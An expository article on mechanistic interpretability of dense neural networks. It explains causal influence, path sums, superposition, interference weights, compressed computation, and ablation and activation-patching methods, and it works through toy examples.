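# Reading the weights of dense neural networks and tracing causal influence between units

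## Units, weights and causal influence

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are determined by an automatic training procedure rather than by a programmer. Anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly, but knowing what the weights do is much harder. In most modern networks, each number computed at one stage feeds into every number at the next, so a list of a billion weights gives little idea of which ones account for a particular output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, developed largely in response to this difficulty. Some of its methods trace influence inside a finished network, while others change the training so that the finished network has fewer or simpler connections to trace. All of them depend on what "influence" means,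 and the word covers several quantities that can differ even in a network of four units.

### The parts of a network

A unit is one number that the network computes between its input and its output. In the layers described here, a unit is often called a neuron, and the network computes it by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the products and one more learned number (the bias), and passing the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest such function in common use is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. When a unit is on, a positive weight from it to a later unit raises the later unit's sum, and a negative weight lowers it. The bias sets how large the total of the products must be for the later unit to turn on.

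A layer is a set of units that the network computes together from the same inputs. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every number from the previous layer. The layer's output is h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, b is the list of biases, and W is a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each input. Between two layers of 1,000 units, W has a million entries. A network is dense if almost all of these entries differ from zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts the number of connections per neuron in the thousands for an ordinary language model, and at a few dozen for models that the company trained to keep most weights at zero. Without the ReLU, two successive layers could be replaced by a single layer whose matrix is the product of the two, so depth would add nothing.

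Training starts from random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, where each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this many times. Unless the developers add an extra penalty, the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, so two sets of weights with identical outputs have identical loss, and training does not favour the set that a person could read.

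Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of units, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention blocks move information between positions. For each position, they use the current vectors to compute how strongly to draw on each available position, then copy over a weighted mixture of information from them. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work on each position separately. In the classic design, they consist of two fully connected steps with a nonlinear function between them; many recent models use gated variants such as SwiGLU instead of a plain ReLU. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the stream at any layer equals the initial token vectors plus the outputs of all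 earlier blocks, setting aside the normalisation steps that rescale it along the way. An early block's output can therefore affect a late block without passing through the blocks in between.

### Influence as the result of an intervention

Unit x has a causal influence on unit y, for a given input, if setting x to some other value and recomputing everything downstream changes y. This is the sense of cause used in the structural causal models associated with Judea Pearl, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how it applies to a network. The graph of the computation is the causal graph, and the operation do(x = 0) replaces the formula that computes x with the constant 0 and leaves every other formula unchanged. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) reports that the field generally uses "causal" for methods that make such counterfactual interventions on part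 of the model or on its inputs. A correlation between x and some property of the text is weaker evidence, because the network may never use x for anything connected with that property.

Researchers studying neural networks have an advantage over those in medicine or economics because they can run the same sentence twice, with and without an intervention. A doctor cannot see how the same patient would have fared without the drug. McGrath and colleagues point out that the causal model is known with complete certainty, down to individual parameters, and that researchers can read all variables at once and intervene as often as they like. However, there are enormous numbers of parameters, and they have no obvious meaning.

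Effects come in three varieties, which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduce with an example of Pearl's. A drug acts on a disease. It also gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin acts on the disease too. The total effect of the drug includes both routes, the direct effect leaves out the aspirin, and the indirect effect is what comes through the aspirin alone. For a unit x in a network and a later unit y:

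- the total effect is the change in y when one sets x to a new value and lets all consequences run;
- the direct effect is the change in y when one sets x to the new value but holds all other units at their original values;
- the indirect effect is the change in y when x keeps its original value and the units in between take the values they would have had under the change.

Vig and colleagues used the same scheme to study gender bias, with the input as the cause and a single neuron in place of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their language model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect, as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, one leaves "nurse" in the sentence and sets only that neuron to the value it takes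 when the sentence has "man". To measure the direct effect, one changes the word to "man" and holds the neuron at its value for "nurse". In their models, the direct and indirect effects added up approximately to the total. They rightly call this surprising, because the two effects need not add up to the total in a nonlinear system.

Direct and total effects can differ by any amount. McGrath and colleagues give a toy case in which y = x + f and f = −x. If f is held fixed, raising x by 1 raises y by 1. If f can respond, y stays at zero for every value of x. Deleting x would therefore have no effect on y, even though x connects to y with weight 1.

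### Adding up the paths

For small changes, an exact formula links the effect of one unit, x, on another, y, to the weights. In a network with no nonlinear functions, a small change in x changes each unit in the next layer by that change times the connecting weight. The changes pass through later layers in the same way, and those that reach y add up. A path is a chain of connections from x to y, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. The sensitivity of y to x is the sum of the weights of all paths.

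A ReLU does one thing to this picture. A unit that is off stays at zero when its inputs move slightly, so no small change gets past it, while a unit that is on passes the change along unaltered. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, accordingly treats the ReLUs as gates which, for each input, select a linear subnetwork out of the full one, and he derives the path sums for both cases. For a ReLU network:

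slope of y in x = Σ (over all paths from x to y on which every ReLU is on) of Π (over the connections of the path) w

The sum is the rate at which y changes with x, and it holds only for changes too small to switch a unit on or off. *GLAI* (2025) contains a closely related theorem, which writes a unit's output as a sum over paths, where a product of on/off values determines whether each path counts. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also includes the biases, since each bias feeds a constant into the network that travels along its own paths. For networks with other nonlinear functions, and for attention, one replaces each weight with the local derivative of the corresponding step. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues credit this general version to Bauer (1974) in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023).

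The formula is simple but has many terms. In a network with fully connected layers of 1,000 units, a path from a given unit in layer 1 to a given unit in layer 4 can pass through any of 1,000 units in layer 2 and any of 1,000 in layer 3, which makes 1,000,000 paths. If half the units in the two middle layers are off, 250,000 paths remain, and the next input will leave a different 250,000. From one unit in layer 1 to the whole of layer 4, the dense network has a billion paths. If each unit keeps only four outgoing connections, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which a person can look through in an afternoon.

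Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, can sum over all the paths without listing them. It works backwards from y and stores at each unit the total for everything downstream, so it handles each connection only once. The billion paths from all of layer 1 to one unit of layer 4 run over only about two million connections. But backpropagation returns only the total, which, as Du and colleagues stress, doesn't show whether a few paths dominate. A total near zero may mean that all paths are weak or that strong ones cancel. Earlier researchers who wanted the individual paths had to enumerate them, about 40,000 for a two-layer recurrent network, and had to use an approximation for the larger language model BERT. Du and colleagues found that taking the maximum where backpropagation takes the sum gives the single path with the highest value in the same time, though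 that path may account for only a small part of the total.

### An example with four units

Cancellation and switching both occur in a network small enough to work out by hand. Let a be an input unit, and let

B = ReLU(3a), C = ReLU(3a − 3), D = 2B − 2C.

Unit a has no direct connection to D, so it affects D only through B or C. The path through B has weight 3 × 2 = 6. The path through C has weight 3 × (−2) = −6, and it has an effect only when a exceeds 1, because C has a bias of −3.

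| | a = 0.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 | 6 |
| C | 0 (off) | 3 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| Slope of D in a | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| D after setting a to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in D | 3 | 6 |

At a = 0.5, only the path through B is open and the slope is 6. Slope times activation is 6 × 0.5 = 3, which correctly predicts how much D falls when a is set to zero. At a = 2, both paths are open and they cancel, so the slope is 0. Yet zeroing a lowers D from 6 to 0, twice the fall at a = 0.5. Ranking units by slope would therefore put a last on the input where removing it has the larger effect.

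The prediction goes wrong in the path through C. If a falls from 2 to 0 and only B responds, D falls by 12, as a slope of 6 implies. If only C responds, D rises by 6 instead of the 12 implied by a slope of −6, because C reaches zero when a reaches 1 and cannot fall further. The slope at a = 2 describes a linear network in which C is on, but C turns off halfway through the intervention.

At a = 2, the path through B contributes 12 to D, the path through C contributes −12, and the bias of C, multiplied by −2, contributes 6. The two paths cancel, so arithmetically the whole value of D comes from the bias, which does not depend on a. But the bias reaches D only because a is large enough to turn C on.

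*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows the same problem with one unit fewer. Its example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards, so gradients can assign zero importance to the only input. The paper proposes integrated gradients as a remedy, which average the slope over a range of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that the problem can occur even with a smooth function, which has no sharp corner like the ReLU's. In its example, the output differs from its baseline value by about 0.993, while the slope at the end point is about 0.034.

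Weight, slope and effect of removal are therefore three different quantities. The weight from a to B is 3 on every input, and there is no weight from a to D. The slope of D in a changes with the input. The effect of removal depends on both the input and the replacement value. Replacing a = 2 with 1.5 instead of 0, for example, leaves D unchanged. The weight describes the wiring, the slope describes the response to a small change in a, and the effect of removal describes the response to replacing a's value. None of them is the one true measure of influence, so a claim that one unit "affects" another is unclear until the reader knows which quantity was measured.

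### Circuits

Researchers want to know which parts of a network together carry out a recognisable behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark with the right kind of quote, and seldom want the influence of one unit for its own sake. A circuit is a subset of the units and connections that someone claims carries out such a behaviour. Its nodes may be single units, whole attention heads or MLP blocks, or directions across many units, and its edges are the connections between them. Barez and colleagues report that one branch of this work usually counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a set of inputs that exercise the behaviour. OpenAI tests its circuits in two ways. It removes the rest of the model and checks that the circuit still does the task, and it deletes the circuit's few edges and checks that the model fails at the task.

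Faithfulness is the degree to which such an explanation matches what the original network computes. Good performance on a task is evidence of faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a subset of the network might reach the right answers by a different route, or only on the tested inputs. In the four-unit example, the circuit of a, B and D reproduces the output for every a up to 1, but at a = 2 it gives 12 while the full network gives 6. A researcher who tested only small values of a would have no reason to suspect that C existed.

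The hope of reading such circuits off the weights goes back to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits project at OpenAI. People had long studied what individual units respond to. Olah and colleagues proposed to study the connections just as seriously, down to single weights, for thousands of hours if necessary. Their main subject was InceptionV1, an image classifier, and their best example was a family of units that detect curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one for the same orientation, with one weight for each relative position in the image. The strong positive weights in the grid trace out the curve. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative in those positions. From this they concluded that one can "read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", and they supported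 the claim by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, which produced units that behaved much like the originals. They also held that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The curve detectors are impressive evidence that weights can be legible, but they are a favourable case because the layers are adjacent, the units have a clear visual meaning, and the task has a symmetry that is visible in the weights. Even there, Olah and colleagues left many smaller weights unexplained, and the grids they displayed multiplied two successive sets of weights while ignoring the ReLU between them. They also found units whose weights are harder to interpret because they respond to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They noted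 that if a unit with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

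## Why dense weights are hard to read

If every unit had one clear meaning, a person could at least try to read a dense network one weight at a time, as with the curve detectors. This usually doesn't work because many units respond to several unrelated things, some parts of the network have coordinates with no special meaning, and features can overlap in a way that forces the weights between them to overlap too.

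### Units with several meanings

Polysemantic units have several unrelated meanings; one unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. A single weight between two such units represents several connections, and some of them are unwanted. A positive weight that correctly links cats to fur may also link cats to wheels. Other units have to correct for the unwanted link, so interpreting the weight requires looking at their weights too.

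People usually find out what a unit responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, but this can hide its other meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew all the features in advance. In one experiment, 40 hidden units had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Many units had a large weight from one input and smaller weights from others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations came from its main input, while the weaker ones came from a mixture of inputs. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models. A coherent set of top inputs is also weak evidence that a unit means anything. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite a finding that the top inputs for random directions show coherent patterns about as often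 as those for trained units.

A network with more features than units has to use some units for several features, but this shortage can't be the only cause of polysemantic units. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 hidden units on a task with only eight parts, and its units still served several parts each. They suspect that solutions with shared units vastly outnumber solutions with dedicated ones, which would make training more likely to end in a shared solution. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

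### Coordinates without a meaning

Where a ReLU acts on each unit separately, the units are at least natural objects to study. The residual stream has no such step. Blocks write to it and read from it through matrices, and nothing in this arrangement favours the coordinates in which the file happens to store the stream. Take a stream of two units that carries two features, one in each unit. Then rotate the stream by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the matrix that reads from it:

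| | Original | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing matrix, by rows | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) |
| Reading matrix, by rows | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Reading matrix × writing matrix | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

All eight weights have changed, but the network computes exactly what it did before. The two sparse matrices are now dense, and both units are polysemantic, even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

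The same works for any rotation O in any number of dimensions. If W writes to the stream and R reads from it, then (ROᵀ)(OW) = RW, because Oᵀ undoes O. In a transformer, one would apply O after every matrix that writes to the stream and Oᵀ before every matrix that reads from it (normalisation steps that rescale each coordinate separately need a small adjustment). All these versions have the same loss, so the number of zeros in a matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is a poor guide to how many things it connects.

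A ReLU breaks the symmetry because rotating a vector, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives a different result from applying the ReLU alone. Elhage and colleagues call the coordinates of such a layer a privileged basis. In their small networks, features often lined up with single units once the hidden layer had a ReLU. A privileged basis makes this alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it.

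Rotating the stream's coordinates does not change the product RW. If one feature writes to the stream along direction w and a later feature reads from it along direction r, the effective weight between them, called a virtual weight, is the dot product r · w, which is also unchanged by rotation. The file does not contain this weight, so one has to compute it by multiplying the matrices between the two features. Virtual weights solve the problem of arbitrary coordinates if one knows the features' directions.

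### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more than m features in such a space by using directions that overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Superposition works because most features are rare. A feature for a particular minor celebrity, for example, is absent from nearly all text, so it seldom interferes with other features.

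Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that compresses a list of n features x into m numbers and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error between the input x and the output x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the virtual weight from input feature j to output feature i.

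The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally common and equally important, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so every feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. With b = 0:

| Input x | Before the ReLU | Output x′ |
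|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered cleanly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features are equally active, each is output at half its value. A weak feature can be lost when a strong one is also active, and three equally active features cancel completely.

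Whether sharing dimensions in this way lowers the error depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 on 2% of inputs independently of the others, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.0006. A network that gave two features a dimension each and output a constant for the third would have an error of about 0.02, about thirty times larger. If each feature is 1 on half of inputs, the triangle has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25. Elhage and colleagues saw this switch in the networks they trained. On dense data the networks kept the most important features and dropped the rest, and as the data became sparser, more features moved into shared dimensions. They also showed that a network without the ReLU never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

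The trained networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model, but were more confident that superposition itself would also occur in large networks.

### Interference weights

The triangle also shows how superposition affects weights. The ideal circuit for copying three features is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has rank 3. A matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank 2 at most, so some of the entries that should be zero must be nonzero. This is the only reason for the −0.5 weights. A virtual weight that exists because features share dimensions and has no useful function is called an interference weight.

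The number of interference weights grows quickly with the number of features. With 100 features in 20 dimensions there are 10,000 virtual weights, and a copying circuit needs only 100 of them. If all the directions have length 1, the squares of the virtual weights add up to at least 100²/20 = 500, because WᵀW has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to 100. The diagonal accounts for 100 of the 500. The other 9,900 weights make up at least the remaining 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2, however well the network is trained.

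Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use a network of exactly this shape as the first example in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a short note they call very preliminary. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, and they deliberately stopped training early. They trained a second network from a different random start and plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still did not. This makes sense because the task determines which features need connecting but not which end up as neighbours. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer language model, had similar plots for the weights from features to output tokens. Olah and colleagues take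 the resemblance as a sign that real models have interference weights too.

Agreement between two runs is a less reliable test for interference when features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations strongly influence which features share a dimension, so two networks trained on the same text may well have some of the same interference.

Deleting every weight below some threshold cannot reliably separate real weights from interference weights, because the two can overlap in size. They overlapped in the language model's feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a random sparse matrix, and forced 128 features through 16 dimensions. A has eight blocks, each with about a tenth of its entries nonzero, so roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual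 weights are real connections. The nonzero entries range from 0 to 1, so the weakest real connections are smaller than much of the interference, and a threshold high enough to remove the interference would remove them too. The effect was delicate, though, and did not persist when they trained this model to convergence.

### Telling real weights from interference

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, the value it would have in a larger network with a dimension for every feature. A single weight can then be partly real. If its ideal value is 1 and its observed value is 0.7, the interference is −0.3. The second definition counts a virtual weight as interference if setting it to zero does not raise the loss. In the triangle, the weight of −0.5 between features 1 and 2 is interference by both definitions,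 because its ideal value is 0 and deleting it never makes the output worse.

The two definitions can disagree when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value and a network stores them along one direction. All four virtual weights are then 0.5, and the network correctly outputs (1, 1) for the input (1, 1). The ideal copying circuit has no weights between the two features, so the cross weights are interference under the first definition. But deleting either one halves an output, so they are real under the second. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and argues that it matters for real data, including text, where a few underlying patterns account for much of the variation in many features. Some of what looks like noise between features may therefore help the network produce the right output.

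Both definitions also take a lot of compute to apply. Olah and colleagues train feature dictionaries with tens of millions of entries. Ten million features have a hundred trillion possible virtual weights between them, and each weight would need its own ideal value or deletion test. The researchers therefore used the toy model to try four scores that take little compute. The table describes them for the weight U from input feature j to output feature i.

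| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Size | U itself |
| Expected attribution | U × the average of feature j, counted as zero whenever feature i is off |
| Target-weighted attribution | U × the average of (feature i × feature j) ÷ the average of feature i |
| Frequency | the share of inputs on which both features are on |

They tested each score against the set of weights whose deletion raised the loss by more than 0.0001. At first they measured what share of those weights each score found, but they decided this was the wrong measure because missing one important weight is worse than missing several trivial ones. When they instead measured the total effect on the loss of the weights found, the scores that took little compute looked much more promising.

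Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment independently in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They could reproduce the overlap reliably only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features, which Olah and colleagues had not described doing. Two other methods did far better than all four low-compute scores. One averages gradients between pairs of inputs, and the other, their own, learns a ranking of the weights by gradient descent. Both came close to the ranking that one gets by deleting each weight.

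Arora and colleagues also object to testing weights one at a time, because the effect of deleting two weights together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. They kept the top-ranked weights, deleted all the others at once and measured the loss. With their ranking, some of the reduced matrices had a lower loss than the complete one. The comparison favors their method, which they trained to lower the loss, but it is good evidence that interference weights do harm in this model. It doesn't provide a way to repair the original network, because the virtual weights all come from the same few real ones, and deleting one there would disturb others.

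Interference weights serve no purpose, but they do affect the output. In the triangle, adding 0.2 of features 2 and 3 to the input (1, 0, 0) lowers the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.8. An attacker can combine many such small effects, and Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to small adversarial changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when studying what a model has learned to do, but they aren't fully convinced, and they suggest that whether we can understand whole models may depend on this. They had earlier turned to attribution graphs, which cover one input at a time, to avoid the problem.

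### Circuits that use every unit

So far the hidden layer has only stored features, but networks also compute new ones. If a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has units, the circuits for those functions must share units. Researchers call this compressed computation.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested this on the Universal-AND problem, where a network receives a list of true-or-false inputs and must compute whether both inputs in each pair are true. The standard setting has 1,000 hidden ReLU units and 100 inputs, three of which are true at a time, so there are 4,950 pairs to compute. Earlier theoretical work had solved the problem with sparse connections. Each unit is connected to a small random subset of the inputs and turns on if at least two of them are true, and the output for a pair averages the units connected to both inputs.

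Training produced a different solution, in which every unit is connected to every input by one of only two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in an apparently random pattern. For any given pair of inputs, the 1,000 units therefore fall into four groups: about 560 give both inputs the positive weight, about 190 give it only to the first, about 190 only to the second, and about 60 give both the negative weight. The table shows the activation of a unit in each group, with a bias of 0.05 and no other input true. The output is the sum of the groups' average activations, each multiplied by the factor in the last column.

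| Group of units | Neither input true | Only the first true | Only the second true | Both true | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weight for both | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Positive for the first only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Positive for the second only | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 |
| Negative weight for both | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The bottom row is exactly the AND of the two inputs. The same units divide into groups differently for another pair, so every unit contributes to all 4,950 outputs. Other true inputs add noise to each unit, but averaging over hundreds of units removes most of it. Newgas estimates that the variance of an output is of order s²/d for s true inputs and d units, compared with s/(√d log² m) for the sparse design with m inputs. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate as long as few inputs are true.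 Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours the dense circuit because spreading a computation over many units reduces the penalty. The network did not separate its circuits even when it had one unit available for every pair.

Newgas concludes that researchers who look for a circuit as a sparse subset of connections may be looking for something that isn't there. His checks weaken the result a little. When he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output weights, the outputs drew on the units in a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. Much of the computation may therefore be available in any random layer, with the output matrix merely selecting it, since that matrix could learn a weight from every unit to every pair. A real network needs only some of the pairs and has no such matrix. With ten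 or more true inputs, his network also tended to use cruder solutions.

The evidence that training discovers compressed computation in other tasks has changed repeatedly, as Shi and colleagues recount. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It reached a lower loss than it would have by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into each other's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Later that year, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and trained the network again. With squared error, it computed half the features and ignored the others. It shared units between features only when they penalised large errors more heavily, using 5 to 7 units for each feature and 10 to 12 features for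 each unit. Whether a network shares units in this way can therefore depend on the loss function.

### Recovering a formula from the weights

A weight matrix can be readable even if its individual entries aren't. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to learn a Boolean formula over 16 inputs. The inputs form eight pairs, and the formula is true if both members of at least one pair are true. The first weight matrix looked like noise until they put the columns of each pair side by side and kept only the units that raise the output. The two columns of every pair were then almost identical.

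A pair's code is the set of units on which it has positive weights. For example, the code for inputs 3 and 11 is units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these units adds up the two inputs and has a negative bias, so it usually stays off when one input is true and turns on when both are. Unit 4 also belongs to the codes of three other pairs, so its activation alone doesn't show which pair is true. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, and when both are true, only two of the units that raise the output respond, and a unit that lowers it also responds and offsets them.

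One can recover the whole formula without any inputs or activations by taking the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matching each column to the one it correlates with most strongly. Adler and colleagues tried this on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes and amounts of training data. The matching was nearly perfect whenever the network had learnt its formula well.

This is the clearest case of reading a dense network from its weights alone, but the conditions are favorable. The columns correspond to known inputs, so nobody has to find the features first, and the procedure relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs. Almost all the networks had a single hidden layer. For deeper ones, Adler and colleagues propose splitting every weight matrix into a part that decodes the previous layer's features and a part that encodes them for the next. They describe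 their first attempts as somewhat limited.

### The hypothesis of a larger sparse network

Elhage and colleagues suggested that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, every feature would have its own unit, and each unit would connect to few others. The dense weights would be a compressed copy of this network. If this is right, finding the features and removing the interference would leave weights that a person could read.

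For the toy models, the researchers chose a sparse network and trained a small dense one to imitate it. The Universal-AND network as a whole also imitates a very sparse design, made up of 4,950 separate two-input gates, but no small part of it implements any one gate. A dense network could therefore imitate a sparse one without containing sparse circuits among its own units, in which case deleting units or connections would not uncover any.

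For language models, the support is indirect and includes the plots from two training runs and a result on model size from Shi and colleagues. In one toy model with strong superposition, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, and in a set of open language models it fell roughly as 1/m^0.91. Shi and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the output layer, so their result shows little about the weights in earlier layers. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) introduces the larger sparse network as a hypothesis, even though its explanation of why fine-tuning damages other abilities depends on that network.

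Theory also limits how much larger the imagined network could be. If few features are active at once, the width needed to store them grows only with the logarithm of their number. Computing features takes more width, because the weights have to specify which functions to compute. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit that a layer of width m, with fixed depth and precision, can implement arbitrary lists of at most about m²/log m pairwise ANDs, which is fewer than its number of weights. The bound applies to whole families of tasks, and a particular task may need less width. Some constructions compute many ANDs in few units, but one of them needs a width proportional to the eighth power of a logarithm, a factor of about 25 billion for a million inputs.

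It would count against the hypothesis if the virtual weights between well-identified features remained dense after the best available filtering, or if the supposedly real ones differed between training runs. It would also count against it if removing the interference from a large model damaged its behaviour, as we would expect if the interference is constructive. The hypothesis also assumes that features are directions that add up linearly, and Shi and colleagues mention reported exceptions in some models. Olah and colleagues propose starting with a few virtual weights in a real model, applying the definitions that are hard to compute, and checking whether the scores that are easier to compute agree. They also suggest recovering the sparse weights mathematically, as one recovers a sparse signal from few measurements, but this would work only if the compressed weights are sums of the originals,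 which they now doubt.

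## Measuring influence by intervention and by gradient

The weights of a dense network seldom show which units matter for a particular output, so researchers mostly measure influence by changing a value inside the network, running the rest of the computation, and recording how much the output changes. This doesn't require knowing what a unit means, so it works even for units with several meanings or none. But the result depends on the replacement value, later parts of the network may offset the change, and a large model has too many connections to test one by one. Gradient methods estimate the results of all these tests at once, but their errors are sometimes as large as the effects.

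### Ablation

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly drawn input.

Suppose a unit stays close to 5 on every input. Later units may depend on this 5 as if it were a bias, so zeroing the unit can do a lot of damage even though it carries almost no information. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the variation around it. But a unit that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half also has a mean of 5, a value it never takes, so mean ablation may make later units respond in ways that never occur in normal use. Resample ablation uses only values that the unit takes, but the result varies between draws, so one has to average over several.

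Even a natural value can be unnatural in combination with the others. In the four-unit network, B = ReLU(3a), C = ReLU(3a − 3) and D = 2B − 2C. Suppose that a is 0.5 on half of inputs and 2 on the other half. On the input a = 2, where D is 6, ablating B has these effects:

| Replacement for B | New B | New D | Fall in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 12 |
| Mean | 3.75 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Resampled from a = 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 9 |
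| Resampled from a = 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the intact network, D stays in the range from 0 to 6. Outputs of −6 and −3 occur only because B has changed while C still has its value for a = 2.

Researchers also need a baseline for judging a fall in the output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the ablation of single attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters on which much of this research relies. It sets three conditions for a causal reading. The researcher has to check what the code actually removes, because a head's output passes through a projection matrix before reaching the stream. The score has to be continuous and have room to fall. And the effect has to exceed that of ablating random heads and that of ablating heads from the same layer, on data not used to choose the head. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation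 Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies similar logic to whole blocks of an image model. Its controls disturb the network by the same amount and in the same place as the ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input that the researcher has chosen to differ in one respect. A common test case is indirect object identification, or IOI, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The procedure has four steps:

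1. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and record a metric m. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with the two names swapped, and store all activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with its stored value.
4. Subtract the new value of m from the old one.

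If the result is large, the component carries much of the difference between the two prompts. A component that only detects that some name must come next has the same activation in both runs, so its effect is zero. The method therefore suits studies of how the model chooses between the names, but it doesn't identify everything the model needs for the sentence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the second prompt largely defines the task. If a random name replaces one of the originals in that prompt, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one.

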